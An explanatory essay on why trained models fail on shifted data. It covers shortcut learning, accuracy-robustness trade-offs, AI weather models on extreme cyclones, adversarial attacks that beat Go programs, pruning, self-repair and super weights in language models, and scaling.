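A trained model fails on new data when it relies on patterns that held in its training examples but do not hold elsewhere. Training lowers the average error on the examples without distinguishing lasting patterns from temporary ones. Sometimes a model that ignored the temporary patterns would be less accurate under the conditions it was trained for, so making it more robust means giving up some of that accuracy. In other cases a robust model could have been just as accurate, but training did not find it.

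### Clues that work only in the training data

Suppose a developer trains a model to tell boats from cars. In the training photographs, the background (water or dry land) gives the right answer 98% of the time, and the shape of the object gives it 95% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the most accurate rule is to follow the background whenever the clues disagree, which means ignoring the shape. A model that follows this rule is right 98% of the time, both on the training photographs and on held-out photographs from the same source. But in a boatyard, where the boats stand on dry land, it labels every boat a car, while a model that used only the shape would still be right 95% of the time.

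In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues named this shortcut learning and argued that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of it. They also pointed to related problems in animal psychology and education, so it may be common to learning systems of all kinds. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises evidence that image models use backgrounds or textures as shortcuts and can give different answers for the same object in different surroundings. Training on more photographs with the same bias would not help much, because the shortcut works in those too.

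Now suppose both clues indicate the right answer in every training photograph. A model could use the background, the shape or any mixture of them and still get a perfect score. This is underspecification, where the training data and the held-out test do not determine which of several models the developer gets. The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The researchers found that models with equal scores on held-out data can differ under stress tests, which use deliberately changed data. Underspecification occurs easily in large networks because their many adjustable numbers can fit the same examples in many ways.

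Robustness reduces ordinary accuracy in only one of these two cases. In the 98% example, a developer who wants a model that works in the boatyard must give up three percentage points of ordinary accuracy. In the underspecified example, the developer loses no ordinary accuracy by choosing the robust model, but needs some photographs of boats on land to identify it. Biologists drew a similar distinction for *E. coli*, which can lose an ability because of a trade-off or because it doesn't need the ability in its environment.

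### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that the trade-off exists in an example they constructed. Every case has a label, +1 or −1, which the model must predict from a list of numbers called features. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other features are weak, and each is mostly noise. With 10,000 weak features, each can average only 0.03 in the direction of the label, with noise of standard deviation 1.

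A single weak feature is almost useless, since it has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But averaging 10,000 of them divides the noise by 100, the square root of 10,000. The average is 0.03 in the direction of the label, with noise of 0.01. It has the wrong sign only if the noise exceeds three standard deviations, so it is right 99.9% of the time.

Suppose that someone who knows the label shifts every feature by 0.06 against it. The shift is small compared with the noise in each feature, but it moves the average of the weak features from 0.03 on the right side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.94, so it keeps its sign. The last row of the table shows the most accurate classifier possible, which weights all 10,001 features by how informative they are.

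| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary data | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Best use of all the features | 99.95% | 0.6% |

No classifier can avoid this, because the shifted weak features of one class look exactly like the ordinary weak features of the other. In ordinary data, the strong feature and the weak ones disagree almost only in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. After the shift, they disagree in the 95% of cases where it is right. A classifier that follows the strong feature in a fifth of disagreements, instead of always following the weak ones, therefore loses 1 percentage point of accuracy on ordinary data and gains 19 on shifted data. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can achieve a better trade-off. Any classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data is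 at most 19% accurate after the shift, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. More training data does not change these limits.

Choosing the strong feature is a hedge, like design B in the opening table. It gives the higher average accuracy if more than about 5% of cases are shifted. Developers can make this choice with adversarial training, a form of robust optimisation in which they search for the most damaging small change to each training example and train the model on the changed version. In this example, it produces a classifier that is 95% accurate with or without the shift.

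The classifier is vulnerable to coordinated changes in its weak features. If each feature moved by 0.06 in a random direction, the shifts would nearly cancel and the average would still be right 99.9% of the time. The classifier is therefore extremely robust to independent faults in its inputs but has no protection against a fault they share, as with the two identical units on Ariane 5. An attacker can produce such a change deliberately, and ordinary changes in the data can also produce one in some cases, as the boatyard shows.

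Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the effect in real images. Adversarial training made a model more accurate on ordinary images of handwritten digits with only a few training examples, but less accurate with the full training set. In simple classifiers trained on the digits, adding features less closely related to the label raised accuracy and lowered robustness.

### Could an image model be both accurate and robust?

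Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image classes do not overlap as the classes in that example do. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, an attacker may usually change each pixel by up to 0.031, but the two closest training photographs from different classes are 0.212 apart. The gaps in the other three collections they measured were also more than twice the usual attack size, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

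If the gap between classes is more than twice the size of the attack, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. Suppose a cat image is at least 0.2 from every possible dog image and an attacker moves it by 0.03. It is then at most 0.03 from a cat image and at least 0.17 from any dog image, so the classifier still labels it a cat. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, not from the task itself.

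However, building this classifier would require knowing every possible cat and dog, and Yang and colleagues could measure distances only between the images in their collections. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee a gap between all possible images. The measurement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the example with 10,000 weak features would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 cases from that example, every pair with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The theorem requires a gap of only 0.12, but no classifier for that data is both very accurate and robust.

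Human sight is better evidence that such a classifier exists for photographs, because people recognise objects accurately and changes of this size rarely confuse them. But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that a robust classifier can exist without any method being able to learn it. Its theorem concerns a family of tasks in which one fragile feature always gives the answer. Several sturdier features together also determine the answer, by a rule that differs from task to task. A learner can easily find the fragile feature and get a perfect score on ordinary data. Every task also has a perfectly robust classifier, but any learning method will average less than 51% under attack, barely better than guessing, because the examples contain too little information about the rule.

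Experiments suggest that image models in 2020 had not reached the point where more robustness requires less accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improved both accuracy and robustness for two of the three robust training methods. This fits Kitano's argument that trade-offs may appear only once a system is sufficiently optimised. But *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) reports that methods which discourage shortcuts still often reduce accuracy on data like the training data.

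### Removing the strongest cyclones

Weather forecasting allows a more controlled test of what a model can do without relevant examples. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes over a short period, usually six or twelve hours. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, FourCastNet, on different versions of the same weather records for 1979 to 2015 (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*). The records come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

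In one version of the training data, the researchers removed every moment when sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they made a control version of the same size that kept all the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each version, with different random starting values, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

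In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in a single day. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms reached Category 5 pressures, below 970 hectopascals, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then strengthening slowly, with the pressure above 980 hectopascals for the whole five days. A forecaster who relied on these models would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and would have had no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

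The same thing happened across the 20 cyclones. When the forecast began while a storm was still weak, the models trained without strong storms had some success for about a day, until the pressure approached 988 hPa. Then the predicted strengthening nearly stopped. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. The control models did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

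Yet the models trained without strong storms predicted the paths of these cyclones as well as the others did. They also predicted global weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones equally well. The usual average scores therefore did not reveal the failure.

Sun and colleagues also trained models without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These models forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested in that basin, and many of the forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the model did about as well as the one trained on the full data, presumably because it had learned from strong cyclones in other oceans. Storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although the training data contained plenty with equally low pressures. Temperature contrasts drive those storms,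 whereas tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapour.

So a model's training data can cover an event that has never happened in one place if something with similar physics has happened elsewhere. The experiment used only one type of extreme weather and one model, chosen because it needed little compute to train. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same difficulty because they learn in a similar way, but the experiment did not test this. It also compared versions of the model trained on different data, not versions optimised to different degrees, so it cannot show whether a less optimised forecaster would have done better.

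### AI and physical forecasts of extremes

Physical weather models offer a rough comparison. They calculate the weather mainly from equations for air, heat and moisture. Meteorologists also tune these models, but they do not fit the whole model to past weather, as developers of AI weather models do.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all land outside Antarctica in 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES, but HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length for heat, cold and wind that broke local records from 1979 to 2017. The result was the same for 2018. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the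 record, as if forecasts for each place had a soft limit. The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so one would be a poor backup for another.

AI appeared better in ordinary weather and physics-based forecasting better in extremes, resembling the crossing of designs A and B in the opening table. But Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was unfair, because a model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES calculates one possible outcome.

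Suppose that tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30 °C or 40 °C, and 40 °C would be a record. The AI model forecasts 35 °C, so it never forecasts the record. A single physical run forecasts it half the time. The objection therefore explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it does not by itself explain why their errors were larger when a record occurred. On days that reach 40 °C, a forecast of 35 °C has a squared error of 25. A single run is right half the time and 10 °C off the other half, so its average squared error is 50. If HRES had smaller errors on record days, it must have had another advantage, such as finer resolution or less bias.

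Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing sets of forecasts. The European centre runs its physical model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, which gives a probability for each outcome. Newer AI models also produce such sets, and two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, gave better probabilities than the physical model for every level of extreme heat over land in 2022, including records. Three days ahead, their error scores for whether a record would occur were 24% and 21% lower than the physical model's.

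Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of the physical model's forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction based on past forecasts reduced the physical model's figure to between 9% and 16%, so much of the problem was a bias that meteorologists can remove. Even then, its probabilities for extreme heat were less accurate than the AI models'.

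The result depends partly on which dataset is used as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European centre's own estimates of current conditions. When they used ERA5 instead, the physical model did better on records at some times of day. The two datasets share only about 317,000 record-breaking cases for 2022, out of about 623,000 in ERA5 and 796,000 in the other. The AI models again did better when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast, while 62% to 63% were hotter than every forecast from the physical model.

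For record heat, the models with the best average scores also did best in the extremes, which counts against the strong claim. This evidence covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say it does not rule out poor performance beyond the training data. It is compatible with the cyclone experiment. A heat record is the highest temperature at one place, so the training data may include hotter days elsewhere, produced by similar weather, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the whole tropics. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too.

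AI forecasts of cyclones still have mixed results. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, FGN gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the European physical model. But FGN and another AI model tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physical model stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The AI models may partly be reproducing a bias in their training data, ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds.

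Paths may be easier to forecast because they depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare even when the storm is. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that Pangu-Weather, one of the models in Zhang's comparison, forecast cyclone paths better than physical models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse than they did on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

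### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. By the early 2020s, the best Go programs were far stronger than any human. They had learned mainly by playing huge numbers of games against themselves. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat one of these, KataGo. The new program won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat the new program.

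The attacking program let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo incorrectly evaluated the danger to the ring and lost it. The same method worked against several other strong Go programs. People can learn to use it themselves, and they can easily teach a novice to defend against it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new attackers against each one. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move (the table gives approximate numbers). They estimate that it is already superhuman at 64 positions per move.

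| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions added to training (December 2023 version) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions added to training (December 2023 version) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More attack positions added (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
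| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of neural network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of the program's training games, at most a few tenths of a per cent, started from positions like those in the ring attack. The new versions defended well against the original attacker but not against retrained ones. One retrained attacker exploited a quite different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

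For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, and the new attacker won most games unless KataGo searched deeply. The defence therefore made attacks harder without removing the weakness. All the attackers in the series used some form of ring. The rings look much alike to a human, but KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

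The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might make it bad at judging a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but had the same weakness. It even lost 2.5% of its games against the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

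That leaves self-play as a likely cause. A program that misjudges rings plays against a copy that misjudges them in the same way, so neither is likely to exploit the mistake and training is unlikely to correct it. Tseng and colleagues did not test this directly, but they suggest training against a varied population of opponents or letting the program keep learning while others attack it.

These results describe the programs of 2022 to 2024, but they separate two questions that are hard to separate for images: whether performance and robustness basically conflict, and whether robustness takes extra training. In Go, playing well does not basically conflict with being hard to exploit, because a perfect player would not lose to a weak opponent's tricks. KataGo's weakness was therefore not an unavoidable result of its strength. Removing it does take training, however. Tseng and colleagues used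 18% of the defender's training games for play against attackers and were willing to accept some loss of ordinary strength, which KataGo's developer was less willing to do. With a fixed amount of training, a developer who cares only about results against normal opponents has little reason to devote many games to rings.

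## Do neural networks have redundancy as organisms do?

Many neural networks can lose most of their weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and remain almost as accurate on ordinary test data. Yet some large language models produce gibberish after losing a single weight out of billions. Yeast can also lose some genes but not others, but many of the dispensable genes have no backup and are just unnecessary in the laboratory. Many dispensable weights similarly seem to be unnecessary for the test data rather than backed up by other weights.

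### What pruned networks get wrong

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero so that it needs less memory and computing. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues pruned networks that label photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training, and trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effects of pruning from chance. They also tested quantisation, which keeps every weight but stores it less precisely.

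In the table, a class counts as shifted if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. An image counts as having changed label if the compressed networks' most common answer differed from that of the original networks.

| Version of the network | Accuracy | Classes that shifted (of 1,000) | Images that changed label (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
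| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| All weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| All weights rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing half the weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the losses fell mainly on a small group of classes. The smallest numbers in the table mean little, because about 50 classes would appear to shift by chance at the researchers' threshold for significance. Even rounding to 16 bits, which hardly affects accuracy, changed the label the network gave to 2,019 images. Removing 30% of the weights therefore had little detectable effect, while removing 90% had a far larger effect than chance would produce.

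Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to examine a sample of the images. Of the images whose label changed, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. The images whose label changed were also more likely to show several objects or to have a wrong or inadequate official label, so some of the changes are not real mistakes. In a separate collection of celebrity photographs, the images whose label changed were more likely to have features that were rare in the training data. Hooker and colleagues conclude that much of a network's apparently spare capacity helps it with unusual cases.

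Pruned networks also did worse on corrupted images. Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy on images with impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values, from 42% to 25%. Accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on images with two other kinds of pixel noise. For the other nine corruptions in Hooker and colleagues' table, including blur and fog, it fell by 4 to 6 points, close to the 4-point loss on clean images. The researchers report these losses as percentages of the original accuracy, which makes them look larger because accuracy on corrupted images was already low before pruning.

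They also conclude that quantisation does less uneven harm than pruning, but this depends on whether the networks are matched by accuracy or by memory saved. The 8-bit networks were exactly as accurate as those with 30% of their weights removed, but more classes shifted in the 8-bit networks. Rounding from 32 bits to 8 saves three-quarters of the memory for weights. Removing 70% of the weights saves slightly less, and it shifted more classes (372) than rounding did.

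Language models may lose different things when pruned. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares the internal features of three small language models before and after pruning. A feature is a pattern of activity that appears on particular kinds of text. Rare features survived much better than common ones. This casts some doubt on the idea that pruning mainly harms rare cases, but a model can keep a feature and no longer use it correctly, and the comparison does not include tests on unfamiliar text.

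Pruning during training is also an easy test of redundancy to pass, because the remaining weights can adjust, much as rare yeast mutants adapted to the loss of an essential gene. Hooker and colleagues add that networks that started small had not matched the accuracy of large networks pruned later, so some weights may be useful mainly while the network is learning. To find out whether a finished network has backups, researchers have to remove parts without retraining it.

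### What happens when a layer is missing

A language model gives every possible next word a score. In the usual design, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model calculates the scores from the final total. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it had produced for a different statement.

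McGrath and colleagues then compared the disabled layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred word with the change in later layers' contributions. In the middle of the network, later layers compensated for about 70% of the loss. Sometimes another attention layer, which brings in information from earlier words, increased its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. In other cases, later layers that normally lower the preferred word's score lowered it less.

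The second response can look like repair even though nothing has taken over the missing layer's job. Suppose an early layer raises the right word's score by 1 and a later layer responds by lowering it by 0.6, so together they add 0.4. If a researcher disables the early layer, the later one has nothing to respond to, and the score falls by only 0.4 instead of 1. This would be measured as 60% self-repair. At layer 23 of 32, where the compensation was most regular, almost all of it was of this kind.

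Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads, which are parts of a layer, in several families of models reading ordinary text. Many later layers compensated for the missing head, but the amount of this self-repair varied greatly from word to word. Often it restored little, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair after removing heads in the last layer, where no later layer could respond. Before calculating the scores, the model divides the running total by its size. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. For example, suppose the right word has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5. If the remaining 9.5 is scaled up by 2%, it becomes 9.69, and the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. They estimate that this rescaling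 accounts for roughly 30% of self-repair, though they don't regard the figure as precise.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers also counteract one another even when nothing has been removed. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, and it reversed more when that layer had added more. This correction was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. It resembles the feedback in Black's amplifier, which reduces the effect of any change in the tube, not only damage. But it can't explain all self-repair, because Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in GPT-2, which lacks this pattern.

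Some parts of a neural network seem able to take over from others. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom bought a drink for", a model should continue with "Anna". Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name, and "backup" heads in later layers that copy it when researchers disable the usual ones. But Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text with nothing disabled. They suggest that many heads can do such a job, and that a later one does it if no earlier one has. This is closer to degeneracy than to redundancy, because the heads overlap in function but are not identical. Heads with more basic functions, such as attending to the previous word, do not seem to have backups.

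### One weight in seven billion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one particular weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. Its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, about what guessing would give. When they instead set 7,000 of the other largest weights to zero, some larger than this one, average accuracy fell only to 69%.

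This "super weight" is in an early layer, where it helps produce one enormous number that passes almost unchanged through the rest of the network, whatever the text. Removing the weight makes common words such as "the" much too likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9%. Restoring the enormous number by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight has other effects.

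Later layers evidently can't make up for this loss, which is consistent with the Hydra results, where compensation was strongest in the middle of the network. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers add little to the final scores directly but affect them greatly through later layers, so a fault in an early layer can disrupt many later calculations.

Yu and colleagues found no more than six super weights in any model they examined, but it is unclear how many models have any. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms the collapse in some of the same models. In others, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, removing the largest weights did no harm. Those models may still have super weights, because a super weight need not be among the largest. Yu and colleagues located theirs by looking for unusually large values that the model computes as it runs.

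Other parts can also be critical in one model but not in another. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing a single channel, one position in the list of numbers passed between layers, made LLaDA-8B repeat itself endlessly. Removing the strongest channel from the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B reduced its accuracy only slightly. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that many open models also depend heavily on a very small number of "experts", subnetworks that the model switches on as needed.

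These models are "robust yet fragile", like the optimised forests. A fault that zeroed one weight at random would hit Llama-7B's super weight about once in 7 billion times, but anyone who knew its position could ruin the model at once. The image network that Bauer and colleagues studied was similar, in that its performance depended strongly on only about ten combinations of its 270,000 parameters. Developers can easily protect a super weight, but only after someone has found it. Yu and colleagues store it precisely when they compress the rest of the model.

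### Why fitting data smoothly takes many parameters

Spare parameters may also have a use other than backup. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit them at all. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, L, the largest change in the model's output per unit of change in its input. If L is small, a small change in the input can't change the output much.

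Suppose there are n training examples, each a list of d numbers, and the model has p parameters. Leaving out constants and slowly varying factors, the theorem is

L ≥ √(nd/p).

A model with about n parameters can usually fit n examples, but if each example consists of d numbers, L (the maximum rate at which the model's output changes as its input changes) is then at least about √d. Keeping L near 1 takes about n times d parameters. For example, with 10,000 examples of 100 numbers each, L is at least about 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters, 5 for one with 40,000 and 1 for one with a million.

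The proof uses the fact that, in many dimensions, a smooth function is close to its average at almost every input. A particular smooth function therefore has a probability of only about e^(−nd/L²) of matching the random errors in the labels. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For at least one of them to be likely to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the limit above.

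The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that the model fits some of that noise, so a developer can avoid the limit by stopping training earlier. It also assumes that the parameters are not extremely large, that the model's output varies smoothly with them, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which smooth functions stay near their averages. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this condition, but real photographs may not. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a related result without it, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further cases, such as data where each example depends on the previous one.

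Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a smooth model of ImageNet might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were then training for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call their estimate highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the right value of d, the number of independent dimensions in the data. A photograph has far fewer independent dimensions than pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

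Compressing a large network doesn't avoid the limit either, because the relevant number of parameters is essentially that of the compressed version. Removing 90% of a network's parameters raises the lower limit on L by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. This might help explain why pruned networks cope badly with pixel noise, but the higher limit doesn't show that Hooker and colleagues' networks became less smooth.

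A smooth model can still fail completely on new data. To show that about nd parameters can be enough, Bubeck and Sellke construct a function with a smooth bump around each training example. Each bump is as high as the example's label and shrinks to zero at a distance of 1. If the examples are at least 1 apart, the function fits them all perfectly and smoothly. But the function is zero outside the bumps, and in many dimensions almost every new case falls there, even if it comes from the same source as the training data. Smoothness therefore protects against small changes to familiar inputs, but not against larger ones, such as a change from a photograph of a boat at sea to one of a boat on dry land.

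### Damage inside and changes outside

Testing under easy conditions makes both yeast cells and neural networks seem to have more spare parts than they do, which is the best parallel between them. The reasons they tolerate damage are less alike. Mutation can damage an organism's genes in every generation, while a trained network normally runs with all its weights intact, and its owner can replace a faulty copy with a perfect one. Training therefore doesn't directly reward a network for having spare weights that help it survive damage. Dropout does reward tolerance of missing parts, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. They call the effect an apparent waste of parameters and speculate that training may sometimes break parts of a network, so that tolerating missing parts helps it learn. Nobody has shown that this happens. Self-repair could also be a by-product,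 as much of the degeneracy in organisms may be.

A network that tolerates missing parts may still fail when its inputs change. Suppose a developer runs three identical copies of the model that tells boats from cars by the background, and takes a majority vote. Any one copy can fail without affecting the answer, but all three still classify a boat in a boatyard as a car. A single model that used only the shape would usually classify that boat correctly, even if losing one critical weight would ruin it. Identical copies fail on the same inputs, as the two identical units on Ariane 5 did.

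Tolerance of missing parts and tolerance of unfamiliar inputs may still be related in practice, since pruning made Hooker and colleagues' networks more sensitive to noise. Dropout made some of Yang and colleagues' image networks more robust, but it also made them more accurate, so the gain in robustness may have nothing to do with tolerance of missing parts. A better test would take networks that are equally accurate on ordinary images but differ in how many parts they can lose, and compare how they perform on the same unfamiliar images.

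## Have larger models and broader training reduced the failures?

Larger models and broader training have reduced many of the failures that occur when data change, usually without making models less accurate on familiar data. This is the strongest evidence against a general trade-off between performance and robustness. But broader training also covers more conditions, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from models coping better with unfamiliar ones.

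### Accuracy on familiar and shifted images

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 image models in *Accuracy on the Line*. The models ranged from old methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training images, to modern neural networks. They tested each model on held-out images from the same source as its training data and on images from a different source. The second source was sometimes a close imitation of the first, such as new photographs gathered in the same way, and sometimes satellite images from later years or pictures from wildlife cameras in new places.

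Models that did better on familiar images also did better on shifted ones. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the original test images explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a later reproduction of the dataset. The figure was 98.4% for satellite images. For wildlife photographs, it was 88% among models first trained on ImageNet and 54% among the rest.

The relation is a straight line only on the probit scale, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose a change in the data lowers every model's accuracy by half a unit on this scale.

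| Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data | Percentage points lost | Errors multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 99.87% | 99.38% | 0.5 | 4.6 |

The most accurate of the three models loses the fewest percentage points of accuracy when conditions change, but its error rate grows by the largest factor. It is therefore the least robust of the three if robustness is measured by the relative growth in errors. A user choosing between them can ignore this difference between the measures, because the same model is the most accurate in both conditions.

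Miller and colleagues also found that changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line relating accuracy in familiar conditions to accuracy in new ones, but not off it. Longer training is more optimisation, and here it improved performance in conditions not covered by the training. This is strong evidence against the claim that optimisation always reduces robustness. Kitano's argument that trade-offs appear only near the limit could still hold, because nobody knows how far these models were from it.

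### Where the line breaks

Results on medical images were much less regular. The models learned to recognise breast cancer in tissue samples from some hospitals and were then tested on samples from another hospital, which stained and photographed its tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from the original hospitals, accuracy on the new samples ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this variation, and training on heavily altered copies of the images only reduced it. A hospital choosing among these models would therefore learn very little from their ordinary test scores about how they would perform on its own samples.

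Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy training data and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer, can be enough to produce this negative correlation. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower limit on the error and identify the conditions that make it large.

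This might happen when a model learns wrong labels. To learn one, the model needs something that distinguishes that example from correctly labelled ones, and an irrelevant detail will do. This causes few errors while such details stay roughly as they were in training, but can cause many more once they change. Sanyal and colleagues say that shortcuts can have the same effect, because they overshadow the more complex features that a model should use.

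### Different data or just more data?

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image model trained on pictures and their captions. It lost much less accuracy on shifted images than other models that were equally accurate on familiar images. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) credits this work with showing that a model with enough data can be as robust as people are and come close to the best available accuracy on familiar images.

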